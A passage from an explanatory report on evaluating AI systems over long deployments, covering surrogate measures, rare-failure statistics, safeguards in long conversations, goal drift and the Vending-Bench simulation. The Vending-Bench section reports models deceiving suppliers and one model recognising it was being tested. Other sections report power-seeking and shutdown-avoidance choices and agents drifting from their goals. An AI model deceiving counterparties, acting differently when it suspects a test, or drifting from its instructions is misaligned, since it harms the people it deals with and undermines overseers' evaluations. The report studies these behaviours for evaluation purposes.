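| Naive estimate, percentage points | 4.9 | 8.7 | 11.0 | 11.7 | 10.8 | 8.5 |
| Surrogate index, percentage points | 1.1 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.1 | 6.5 | 6.4 |

The Riverside programme urged people to take any job they could find, and its large early effect faded. After six quarters, the naive estimate was therefore nearly twice the true effect, while the index was already close to it. But the index was far too low after one quarter, so it also needed a long enough follow-up. Its standard error at six quarters was about half that of the nine-year result, because it ignores changes in employment unrelated to the early outcomes.

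*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports that, after the first month, estimates of a treatment's effect from an index were indistinguishable from estimates based on 18 months of actual revenue. A policy tuned directly to the first months' revenue did not detectably outperform the status quo.

The index depends on two strong assumptions, Prentice's condition and comparability. Nobody can check Prentice's condition in ordinary use because the late outcomes are missing. Comparability requires early outcomes to predict late ones equally well in both sets of data. Athey and colleagues could test both assumptions because they had all nine years of results. At six quarters, Prentice's condition held up well, but the sites differed by a small and statistically significant amount. Without Prentice's condition, the six-quarter data would be compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 percentage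 points.

Comparability may be a particular problem for AI advice. If the careers adviser writes people's applications, it may get them interviews for jobs they are unlikely to be offered. An extra interview would then be less likely to lead to a job than it was in the older records, and the index would overstate the adviser's benefit.

### How a better surrogate can go with a worse outcome

A treatment can improve a surrogate and make the real outcome worse, even when people who do better on the surrogate usually do better later. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. It can happen when the treatment raises the surrogate in a way that doesn't improve the outcome, and also does harm in another way. Practice scores normally reflect understanding, but the ordinary chatbot raised them by supplying answers, and presumably reduced the thinking that leads to understanding.

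The paradox can also arise when a treatment affects people differently. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of a change that makes loyal subscribers much more active but slightly puts off those already likely to leave. Average activity rises while the number of subscribers falls. The same could happen with advice. Suppose a more cheerful chatbot raises satisfaction by half a point among the 90% of users with minor problems, without affecting their recovery. Among the 10% with serious problems, satisfaction falls by half a point and the share who recover falls by 20 percentage points. Average satisfaction then rises by 0.4 points, while the overall recovery rate falls by 2 percentage points.

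Reversals like these seem to be rare in the technology industry, which has the most experience with the problem. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. Most participants weren't worried that a change with a good short-run effect would have a bad long-run one. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, a decision made after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. It was often hard to find a better surrogate for the long-run outcome than its own early value.

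*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023), also based on 200 tests at Netflix, concludes that the benefit of running more, shorter tests probably outweighs the greater reliability of long ones.

But the exceptions that Sigerson and colleagues list look a lot like pleasing advice, because lower quality attracted people at first and put them off later. Facebook switched off some of its quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Viewing time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

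The 95% figure may fail to carry over to AI advice for other reasons too. Platforms measure things like activity and revenue, and a user can stay active for years on a service that does them no good. Two months is also a short time in which to judge career advice. And platforms tend to stop an experiment early if its effect is very large in either direction, so their records of long experiments leave out some of the largest effects.

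Surrogates can also stop predicting later outcomes when people try to raise them directly. One workshop participant described a platform that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60. If the platform then sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 will rise, but the link with day 60 will no longer hold. Training a chatbot on immediate ratings has the same weakness, because it will favour anything that raises ratings, even if highly rated advice was good advice in the past.

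### Luck, dropouts and small effects

Later outcomes are closer to what people care about, but harder to interpret. Suppose a plan has a 70% chance of success and the alternative has a 50% chance. The first plan is the better recommendation, but it will still fail 30% of the time. If the two outcomes are independent, then in 15% of cases the recommended plan fails and the rejected one would have worked, and people who judge the adviser by that one result will wrongly conclude that the advice was bad.

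The shopping experiment avoided this problem because a television's resolution doesn't depend on luck. Most real outcomes do depend on luck, so a user's rating after the event mixes the quality of the advice with chance. Averaging removes most of the noise but takes many users. If one adviser's users succeed 60% of the time and another's 55%, a trial needs about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

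Effects also tend to become harder to detect as other influences accumulate. *LLM Support for Tutors* describes a trial of Tutor CoPilot, an AI that helps human tutors while they teach. With it, 66% of pupils passed the test at the end of a lesson, compared with 62% without it, but end-of-year exam results showed no significant improvement. The benefit may have faded, or it may have lasted but been too small to detect among the other influences on exam results.

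People also drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, for about a year. Only 439 of the original 1,182 (37%) answered the second survey. The study uses a standard statistical correction that estimates who was likely to return and adjusts the results. This correction relies on assumptions about why people left, which can't be checked by asking the 63% who didn't respond.

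Dropouts make it harder to tell how many people the AI's advice helped. Suppose 60% of the people who returned say that it helped them. If 37% of the group returned, the share for the whole group could be from 22% to 85%, depending on what the others would have said. If 95% returned, as in the UK trial, it must be between 57% and 62%.

The companion study was also observational, so users chose how much to use the service. Its title says that sustained companionship with AI "predicts" lower well-being, perhaps partly because people whose lives are getting worse turn to AI more. Randomised trials avoid that problem but have mostly been much shorter. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a language model about relationships every day for five days, and asked the last questions straight after the fifth conversation.

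Over five days, people's views of the model's competence and usefulness changed, as did how close they felt to it. Repeated use explained more of this change than whether the model had personal information about them. A rating therefore depends partly on how often someone has used the AI, so evaluators should compare ratings only between people with similar experience.

Trials of six or seven weeks exist for well-being and diet. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week trial of a well-being app for US students, designed to show whether the app improves well-being, protects against a decline, or does both. This requires a control group, because a student whose well-being stays level might have declined without the app.

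*When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) describes a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot. During the trial, the chatbot temporarily lost access to participants' food diaries, and the researchers had to retrain the model that gave the advice. Long trials of an AI system often test several versions of it in turn, which makes it hard to attribute the final result to any one version.

Evaluators can partly correct for luck by checking an AI's calibration, as forecasters do. If the AI gives a chance of success with each plan it recommends, they can compare those chances with how often the plans succeed. This takes many plans, so no single failure counts for much. But an AI could recommend poor plans and estimate their chances accurately, so evaluators also need to know how similar people fared with a different plan.

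## Safety failures that appear only over long use

Some failures appear only after long use, even if an evaluator can judge each answer immediately. More time or more uses give a rare failure more chances to happen, even if the system never changes. The system's behaviour may also change as a conversation or job goes on.

Long conversations can go wrong more often than short ones even if the chatbot's safeguards don't weaken. Suppose each reply has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous, regardless of what came before. A conversation with 5 replies then has a 0.5% chance of containing a dangerous one, and a conversation with 200 replies has an 18% chance. To show that the safeguards weaken, an evaluator has to compare the failure rate per reply early and late in the conversation.

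### Rare failures get more chances

If a failure has probability p on each use, and the uses are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in n uses is

chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For a failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000, this gives:

| Number of uses | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% | 99.995% |

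A test of 1,000 uses would miss a failure that occurs on average once in 10,000 uses about nine times out of ten. In a service with 10,000 uses a day, the same failure would probably occur on the first day.

The formula also shows that passing every test is weak evidence of reliability over long use. A system with a failure rate of 3 in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row, so an evaluator who sees 1,000 passes can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Over a million uses, a rate just under that limit would mean nearly 3,000 failures. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence takes about 30,000 tests without a failure.

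Real uses are rarely independent, because some people encounter failures more often than others. Suppose a chatbot fails 1% of the time for 1% of users and never fails for anyone else. The average rate is still 1 in 10,000, and 10,000 people who each ask one question still have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure. But if a single tester asks 10,000 questions, the chance is only 1%, because the tester is probably not one of the people at risk. Testing with many different users is therefore more likely to reveal a failure than the same number of uses by a few.

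### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request in one test might refuse it every time, or it might comply once in 5,000 attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this difference in probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures in a large deployment from a much smaller test.

They estimate an elicitation probability for each test query, which is the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. One way is to sample many responses to the same query. A cheaper way is to calculate from the model's own word probabilities how likely it is to produce one particular harmful answer. They then convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

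score = −ln(−ln p)

Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of a few known distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, so the highest score should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the size of the deployment.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of eliciting a harmful answer each time it is tried, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 would have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. None of the first 1,000 queries would be likely to produce a harmful answer if tried once, but the developer could foresee the larger risk from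 the trend.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast the worst result among 90,000.

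The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the errors were small in absolute terms, but a developer needs the order of magnitude to know whether a failure will happen once or a thousand times.

The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they make a system look safer than it is. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

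Jones and colleagues also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. Here they varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Their average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The advantage was smaller on the questions where a forecast would be most useful, those where no test prompt had made the bad choice the more likely one. The errors there were 0.14 and 0.18.

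The method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones. But real queries will change as people who want to misuse a model alter their requests until something works, and as ordinary users find new uses for it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) simulates deployment, which could reduce this mismatch if the simulation resembles real use.

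The deployments in these experiments were also at most a thousand times larger than the tests. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue much further, but forecasting from a thousand queries to a billion means extending it over six orders of magnitude instead of three. Because the method treats each query separately, it can't detect a model that becomes less safe over the course of a conversation.

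### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) states that ChatGPT's safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate a fault in its own product, so the admission is good evidence that the problem existed. But OpenAI gave no figures for how often it happened or after how many messages.

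In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* reported that an update had reduced undesired responses by 65–80%. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said the updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. OpenAI has also developed tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

In 2026, OpenAI reported on safety summaries, which give the model safety-relevant context to help it recognise risks that become clear only over time. With them, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe-response performance improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so they sometimes contained errors, and an error could affect every later reply that relies on the summary.

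These results suggest that developers can make long conversations much safer, but they don't establish whether the safeguards still weaken as conversations get longer. A model that is 95% reliable in long conversations might be 95% reliable in equally difficult short ones, or 99.9%. To find out, an evaluator could put the same request at the 5th message of some conversations and the 200th of others. Even if the safeguards don't weaken, a 5% failure rate would mean 5,000 failures in every 100,000 long conversations.

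### When instructions arrive in pieces

There is more published evidence on ordinary performance than on safeguards. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models on the same tasks, both with complete instructions in a single message and with a simulated user revealing the details over several messages. Performance across six kinds of task was 39% lower on average in the longer conversations.

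The models' best attempts got somewhat worse, but most of the loss was in reliability, with results varying much more between attempts. The models usually failed to recover from a mistake. An evaluator who ran each conversation once could therefore see a good result and miss how often the same conversation goes badly.

The cause of this drop is disputed. Liu, Zhu and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch between what the user means and what the model takes the user to mean (*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, 2026). They argue that the models keep their underlying ability, and their remedy recovered much of the lost performance in a range of models.

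Training can also close most of the gap, at least in small models. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) used a model's own behaviour on complete instructions to teach it how to respond when the same information arrives in pieces. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters then reached 92–100% of their single-message performance. According to the paper, even frontier models still have the gap.

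These studies are only indirect evidence about long use, because the longer conversations not only had more turns than the single messages but also lacked information in the early turns. A model that answers before it has enough information could do badly after three messages and no worse after three hundred. To isolate the effect of length, a researcher could give the model full instructions at the start and vary the amount of unrelated conversation before it has to use them.

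### Drifting from a goal

An agent given complete instructions at the start can still stop following them. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) call this goal drift in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. They measure it as a departure from a neutral baseline, either when the environment offers competing goals or after the agent has pursued another goal as a means to an end.

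An evaluator needs a baseline to measure drift because an agent may never have followed its goal perfectly. Suppose someone tells an agent to buy only from low-emission suppliers, and it does so 90% of the time when there is no competing pressure. If the figure is still 90% after a long period of pursuing profit, the agent makes mistakes but hasn't drifted. If it falls to 60%, the drift is 30 percentage points.

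All the agents that Arike and colleagues tested tended to drift more from their goals in settings that required long-term adaptation under adversarial pressure, though some kept to their goals much better than others. Further experiments linked the drift to a tendency to continue patterns already in the context, which grew as the context got longer. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, in which models make more errors when their history contains errors. If an agent has spent a hundred steps maximising profits, another profit-maximising step fits the pattern, even after its instructions require something else.

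*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a follow-up built on the same code, also concludes that pressure from the context can undermine an agent's goals. Both explanations suggest that the content of an agent's history matters as well as its length. Ten steps that conflict with the goal could do more harm than a hundred that fit it, and measuring exposure only in hours or messages would miss this difference.

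### A year of running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests long-running agents by putting a model in charge of a simulated vending machine. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke down after about 18 simulated days. It assumed that its orders had arrived when they hadn't, so its instructions to restock the machine failed. It then searched for a support team that didn't exist, announced that the business was closing, and urgently complained about "unauthorized" fees when the charges continued.

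The original mistake was small, and checking the inventory or waiting for the delivery would have fixed it. Most of the damage came from what the model did next, which a test of placing one order could not have shown.

Newer models do much better. In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It pays $2 a day for the machine's location, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The results below come from that leaderboard and from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). Each figure is an average of five or six runs, rounded to the nearest $100.

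| Model | Money after one year |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,000 |

Andon Labs reports that the best models use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year, with no sign of deterioration. This is evidence that language models don't inevitably break down over long jobs. But models that break down don't reach the top of the leaderboard, so we can infer little from the best models about how common breakdowns are among the rest.

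A model can also be steady without being skilled. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. GPT-6 Astra earns about a quarter of that on average.

A high balance doesn't show that a model behaved safely. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments. An agent may apply such a policy whenever the same situation arises, so one bad decision can lead to many. Calculations that assume independent failures would then be misleading, because the first failure makes later ones much more likely.

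Long use may not have caused the deception. A model might deceive suppliers from its first week, in which case a short test would find it too. Evaluators could calculate the share of emails that were deceptive each month to see whether it rose during the year.

In November 2026, a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, did worse for a different reason. It came 12th, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on Andon Labs' results. The model recognised the benchmark and recalled details from its paper. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as test questions. It also placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices. Its low rank is therefore weak evidence that it loses coherence over a long job. A long simulation may give a model more clues that it is in a test, so making a test longer doesn't always make it more realistic.

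### Length mixed with difficulty

Performance can drop late in a long test because the work has become harder. *AutoVend* (2026) observes that benchmarks for long-running agents commonly add steps towards a defined goal. These steps bring new problems as well as more chances to fail. In *Vending-Bench 2*, trusted suppliers can go out of business, so an agent may face a harder market in its tenth month than in its first. The consequences of its earlier decisions, such as a storeroom full of unpopular drinks, also accumulate.

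An evaluator could separate these effects by copying the simulation in the tenth month and having a fresh instance of the same model continue from the copy. The fresh instance would have the same stock, cash and notes but none of the earlier messages. If it does equally badly, the cause is probably the state of the business or the notes. If it does better, the long message history is the more likely cause.

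Such comparisons need many runs, because chance also affects the results. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) points out that the suppliers in *Vending-Bench 2* are language models, so two runs can diverge even if the agent behaves identically. *E-Commerce Bench* removes some of this variation by making its suppliers' economics reproducible.

Comparing a model's scores on the original Vending-Bench and its successor also can't isolate the effect of a longer run. The successor runs for a full year, but it also adds dishonest suppliers, better tools for notes and reminders, and clearer scoring rules.

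### Runs that stop before they fail

Many systems won't have failed by the time a test ends. Statisticians call such a run right-censored, meaning that any failure would come after observation stopped. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends.

In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) applied the medical methods to AI. They adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, an agent chose to wait or eat, and eating counted as a failure. They ran the test 84,540 times with eight models, and the agent waited until the end in 82.4% of runs.

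The failure rate from a 20-step test is a sound estimate for 20 steps of use, but evaluators can easily misuse it. Suppose an agent has a constant 1% chance of failing at each step, so it lasts 100 steps on average. In a 20-step test, 18% of runs fail, after about 10 steps on average. An evaluator who looks only at the failed runs would conclude that the agent typically lasts 10 steps, a tenth of the true average. An evaluator who treats the other 82% as permanently safe would expect 18% of runs to fail in a 200-step job, but 87% would.

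Dividing the number of failures by the total number of steps observed avoids both errors. A thousand runs would have about 182 failures in 18,200 steps, a failure rate of 1% per step. The total includes every step observed in the runs that never failed.

A single failure rate cannot describe a risk that changes over time. Bogdanov and colleagues instead use a Kaplan–Meier curve. For each period, they calculate the share of ongoing runs that survive, then multiply these shares together. The method is most useful when some runs stop sooner than others. Suppose 10 of 100 runs fail in the first ten steps, and the evaluator's budget then runs out for 40 others. Of the 50 that continue, 10 fail in the next ten steps. The estimated failure rate by step 20 depends on how the evaluator counts the 40 stopped runs.

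| Treatment of the 40 stopped runs | Calculation | Estimated failure rate by step 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counted as successes | 20 ÷ 100 | 20% |
| Left out | 20 ÷ 60 | 33% |
| Counted until they stopped | 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 | 28% |

No method can show what happens after the last observed step. In the marshmallow experiment, 6.2% of runs failed at the first step, and the risk then averaged about 0.7% per step. If it stayed at 0.7%, about 48% of runs would complete 100 steps without failing. But the models differed. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly in the first few steps, while the risk for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small rose again from step 14. A ten-step test would have missed that rise, and a 20-step test can't show whether it continues after step 20.

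The experiment is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as evidence about current AI systems, because the models are old or small and many of the failures came from the roles assigned in the prompts. At each step, agents playing a child had 8.65 times the odds of eating the marshmallow that agents playing an adult had. An agent told to play a child who craves the marshmallow is arguably following its instructions when it eats it. When the researchers removed the roles, almost every agent waited to the end.

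The roles may also explain part of the fall in risk after the first step, much as a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make an agent's hazard rate seem to fall. Once the agents with the most tempting roles have eaten, most of those still waiting were never likely to fail.

The Kaplan–Meier method also assumes that the reason a run stopped is unrelated to its risk of failing. A token limit can break this assumption. If struggling agents use more tokens, they reach the limit sooner, so the test stops the runs most likely to fail next and the estimated failure rate will be too low. Real conversations can have the same bias, because a user who finds a chatbot's replies disturbing may leave before the worst one.

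## Choosing horizons for a safety evaluation

A test shows only what happens while it runs, so an evaluator has to choose its length before knowing when failures will appear. The argument for matching the test to the planned use goes like this:

1. A safety evaluation should help someone make a decision, such as whether to release an AI system.
2. The right decision depends on how much harm the system would do over some period, such as the year after release.
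3. The system's behaviour over a shorter period does not settle how much harm it would do over the whole period.
4. So the evaluation should cover the whole period.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers ties risk management to major deployment decisions, such as releasing a new model or significantly updating an old one. A developer usually makes several such decisions about one system. It might decide this month whether 500 volunteers may try an agent, and in six months whether the agent may spend money without asking. These decisions cover different periods, so each needs its own evaluation horizon.

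### Objections to the matching argument

Some harms are immediate and need little follow-up to evaluate. If a chatbot gives someone working instructions for a weapon, an evaluator can judge the answer that day, and following the user for a year adds little. But the chance that the chatbot gives at least one such answer grows with the number of uses, so the length of exposure still matters.

A focus on immediate harm can also leave slow harms untested. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its plan for severe risks, prioritizes harms that meet several criteria, one of which is being "instantaneous or irremediable". Slow harms can qualify if they are irreversible. Reversible ones, such as growing dependence on AI for everyday decisions, do not qualify, so a developer needs some other reason to run long tests for them.

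Developers also replace models faster than long tests can finish. If a company replaces a model after four months, a twelve-month test that began at release ends eight months too late to inform decisions about using that model. Those decisions can still matter for longer than four months. A household that takes out a 25-year mortgage on an AI's advice keeps the mortgage after the model is gone, and people often stay with a product while the models behind it change. Late results can also show whether short tests of the retired model predicted its twelve-month results well. If they did, evaluators have some reason to trust the same tests on its successor.

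Cost is a more serious problem. To measure how long people take on 50 tasks of about 32 hours each, with two professionals per task, an evaluator has to pay for 3,200 hours of specialist work before testing any AI. That is more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person, and failed attempts and task design add to it. Some other long horizons are cheaper to test. Evaluators can run 30,000 independent uses in parallel, and an agent can work through a simulated year in far less than a year. But evaluators can't shorten the six months it takes to find out whether a real person's new job suits them.

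The third premise has exceptions. A short test may be enough if an early measurement has reliably predicted late harm in similar systems. Some late outcomes may also be unpredictable for anyone, in which case a longer test would mostly measure luck.

An evaluation should cover the whole period that the decision concerns, unless there is good evidence that shorter tests predict results over that period, or the extra information would not justify a longer test. If part of the period is not tested, the evaluator should tell the person making the decision.

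### When a less accurate warning is worth more

Whether to wait for a better answer depends on what people could still do with it. Weather forecasters distinguish a forecast's quality (how well it matches what happens) from its value (how much it helps someone decide). A guide to forecast verification hosted by CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right but of hardly any use.

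The cost–loss model puts a number on value. Someone can pay a cost C for protection that would prevent a loss L, and the harm has probability p. Protection is worth paying for on average when

p > C ÷ L

If delaying a release costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $50 million, the developer should delay whenever the probability of harm is above 2%. The evaluation only has to show whether the probability is above that threshold, not that harm is likely.

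Suppose a company uses an AI agent to order stock. In any quarter there is a 10% chance of a serious failure that would cost $100,000. For $5,000, the company can hand the work back to its staff until the danger has passed. With 30 days' notice the staff can prepare, and the handover prevents $90,000 of the loss. With one day's notice most of the bad orders have already gone out, and the handover prevents only $20,000. The company can buy one of two warning systems.

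| | Warns 30 days ahead | Warns 1 day ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of failures with a warning | 70% | 95% |
| Share of failure-free quarters with a false warning | 20% | 2% |
| Brier skill score against the base rate | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Chance of failure after a warning | 28% | 84% |
| Chance of failure that justifies acting (C ÷ L) | 5.6% | 25% |
| Average cost per quarter | $4,950 | $8,665 |

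(The skill scores treat a warning, or the lack of one, as a forecast of the failure rate that goes with it.)

The late system is far more accurate, but the early one saves the company about $3,700 more per quarter. With the early system, the company spends $1,250 on handovers, loses $3,000 to failures that came without a warning, and has $700 in losses that the handovers could not prevent. With the late system, it loses $7,600 to failures that were predicted too late to stop.

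The early warnings still have to beat the simple policy of handing the work over every quarter, 30 days ahead, which would cost $6,000 on average. If false warnings or missed failures raised the early system's average cost above $6,000, the company would do better with the simple policy.

Forecasters also calculate a relative value, which CAWCR describes as a skill score for expected expense. It measures how much the warnings save over the best policy based on the base rate alone, as a share of the possible saving. In this example, the early system scores (6,000 − 4,950) ÷ (6,000 − 1,500) = 0.23 and the late one (10,000 − 8,665) ÷ (10,000 − 8,500) = 0.89. The late system achieves most of the small saving still possible a day ahead. As with other skill scores, the baseline changes with lead time, so the average costs are the better guide.

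When missing an event would have serious consequences, the guide accepts deliberate over-forecasting of rare events, such as fog at airports, even if it causes many false alarms. For AI, it seems better to keep the probabilities calibrated and act at a lower threshold, because people need different thresholds. For example, a bank and a hobbyist can make opposite decisions based on the same 3% estimate.

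The model is harder to apply when one party pays for protection and another suffers the loss. If the developer in the earlier example would bear only $5 million of the $50 million loss, its threshold for delay is 20%, while society's is 2%. For the worst harms, people may not agree on any figure for L. Evaluators then cannot use the model to settle the decision, but they can use it to calculate how large the loss would have to be to justify a delay.

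### Comparing the options

Evaluators have four main ways to deal with a long deployment, and each can miss something.

| Option | Main advantage | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One horizon matched to deployment | Measures the relevant period directly | Failures after the test ends, and changes in risk during it |
| A curve over several horizons | Shows where reliability falls | Declines that begin after the last point, and changes in the mix of tasks |
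| Short tests with a validated surrogate | Gives an answer before release | Harm that the early measure doesn't reflect, or a link that no longer holds |
| Staged release with monitoring | Involves real users and consequences | Harm that is slower than the stages or that nobody notices |

Suppose two agents each fail in 12% of twelve-month runs. One fails at a steady rate of about 1% a month, and all of the other's failures come in the last month. Both have the same pass rate at twelve months, but the second agent may be much more dangerous in month 13. Plotting the pass rate by month would show the difference, and it need not take any more runs, because evaluators can check the same runs every month.

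Surrogate measures suit companies that release models often. OpenAI plans to use quick, repeatable tests for each release and validate them with periodic deeper investigations. This works only if the investigations look for harms that the quick tests could miss and are recent enough to apply to the current model.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists staged access among its examples of safety measures. A developer might admit only vetted users at first and then let in more people as monitoring results arrive. Each stage should be long enough for the slowest harm it is meant to detect to appear. If a developer starts with 1,000 users and multiplies the number by ten each month, a harm that takes three months to appear will show up among the first users only when a million people are using the system.

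For some risks, monitoring may be the main option. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* argues that many risks of harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, are easier to address with measures like monitoring after release than with pre-release tests. That is plausible, since a campaign's effect depends on who runs it and who sees it. But monitoring detects harm only after it has begun, so it is a poor substitute for testing when the first failure could be irreversible.

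A sensible default is for the developer to plot reliability against horizon from simulated runs before release, make each release stage long enough for the expected harms to appear, and keep following the first users after everyone else has joined. The follow-up would also show whether the short tests had predicted the later results.

### Outcomes that nobody can predict

Some plans depend on things nobody can forecast, such as how shares will perform over a particular decade. Past the predictability limit, a good result doesn't show that the plan was good, so an evaluator has to look at how the AI handles what it can't know.

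An evaluator can check whether an AI is overconfident about a ten-year forecast without waiting ten years. When the best available forecast is the long-run distribution of outcomes, an AI that gives a much narrower range is overconfident. This comparison is itself uncertain, because a century of records contains only ten separate decades.

Reversibility matters more when outcomes are harder to predict. If two plans look equally good, the one that the user can abandon more easily is usually better, because new information may arrive. But keeping options open can mean giving up gains. Someone who keeps $20,000 in an account that pays no interest, instead of one that pays 4% a year, gives up about $9,600 over ten years. An evaluator should therefore check whether the AI weighs what the user would lose by changing course against what they would give up to stay flexible. Rewarding the AI for always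 choosing the most reversible option would also produce bad advice.

An AI should also tell the user which facts would change its recommendation and when to review the plan. Developers can easily train a model to add such statements to every answer, so a better test is to supply one of those facts, such as a lost job or a rise in interest rates, and see whether the AI revises the plan.

Evaluators could use these checks to excuse poor forecasts. Before calling an outcome unpredictable, they should look for any expert or simple method that beats the base rate. Estimates of how far ahead weather can be predicted have changed several times.

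### A safety assessment is a forecast

Suppose a developer finishes testing a model on 1 March and relies on the results until 1 September. The assessment is then a forecast with lead times of up to six months. Unless the developer allows for change, it is a persistence forecast, which assumes that the system will stay as safe as it was in March.

That assumption can fail even if nobody changes the model. Users find new tasks for it, other companies connect it to new tools, and attackers learn which requests get past its safeguards. OpenAI allows for some of this by treating the results of one round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use.

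In its code, the European Commission asks developers for a safety margin that allows for later improvements in capability and for uncertainties in the assessment itself, such as how accurate similar assessments have been. Developers could measure that accuracy as weather services do, by recording dated predictions and checking them later. For instance, a developer might give a 5% chance that it will have to restrict a model within three months and a 10% chance within six.

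One company releases too few models to learn much from such rare events, so developers would need to pool their records or also predict more common events, such as the number of successful attacks found each month. The code already requires some forecasts that people could score. Developers must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and they may give the estimate as a probability distribution.

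New models can quickly make a company's plans out of date. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that, after internal tests over the previous few days, the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. Any plan that assumed OpenAI's next model would stay below that level needed immediate revision. The announcement doesn't show that OpenAI's earlier assessments were wrong, because those covered older models.

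### How long current assessments stand

The EU's code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, requires a report on each covered model before release. Companies must then update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and access to tools have not changed, if a more capable model will come out within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

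The first exemption is risky when harms build up with use, because an unchanged model can cause more harm in its second year than in its first. Other rules partly address this risk by requiring developers to keep monitoring their models after release and to update the report if they have reason to believe their case for the model's safety no longer holds.

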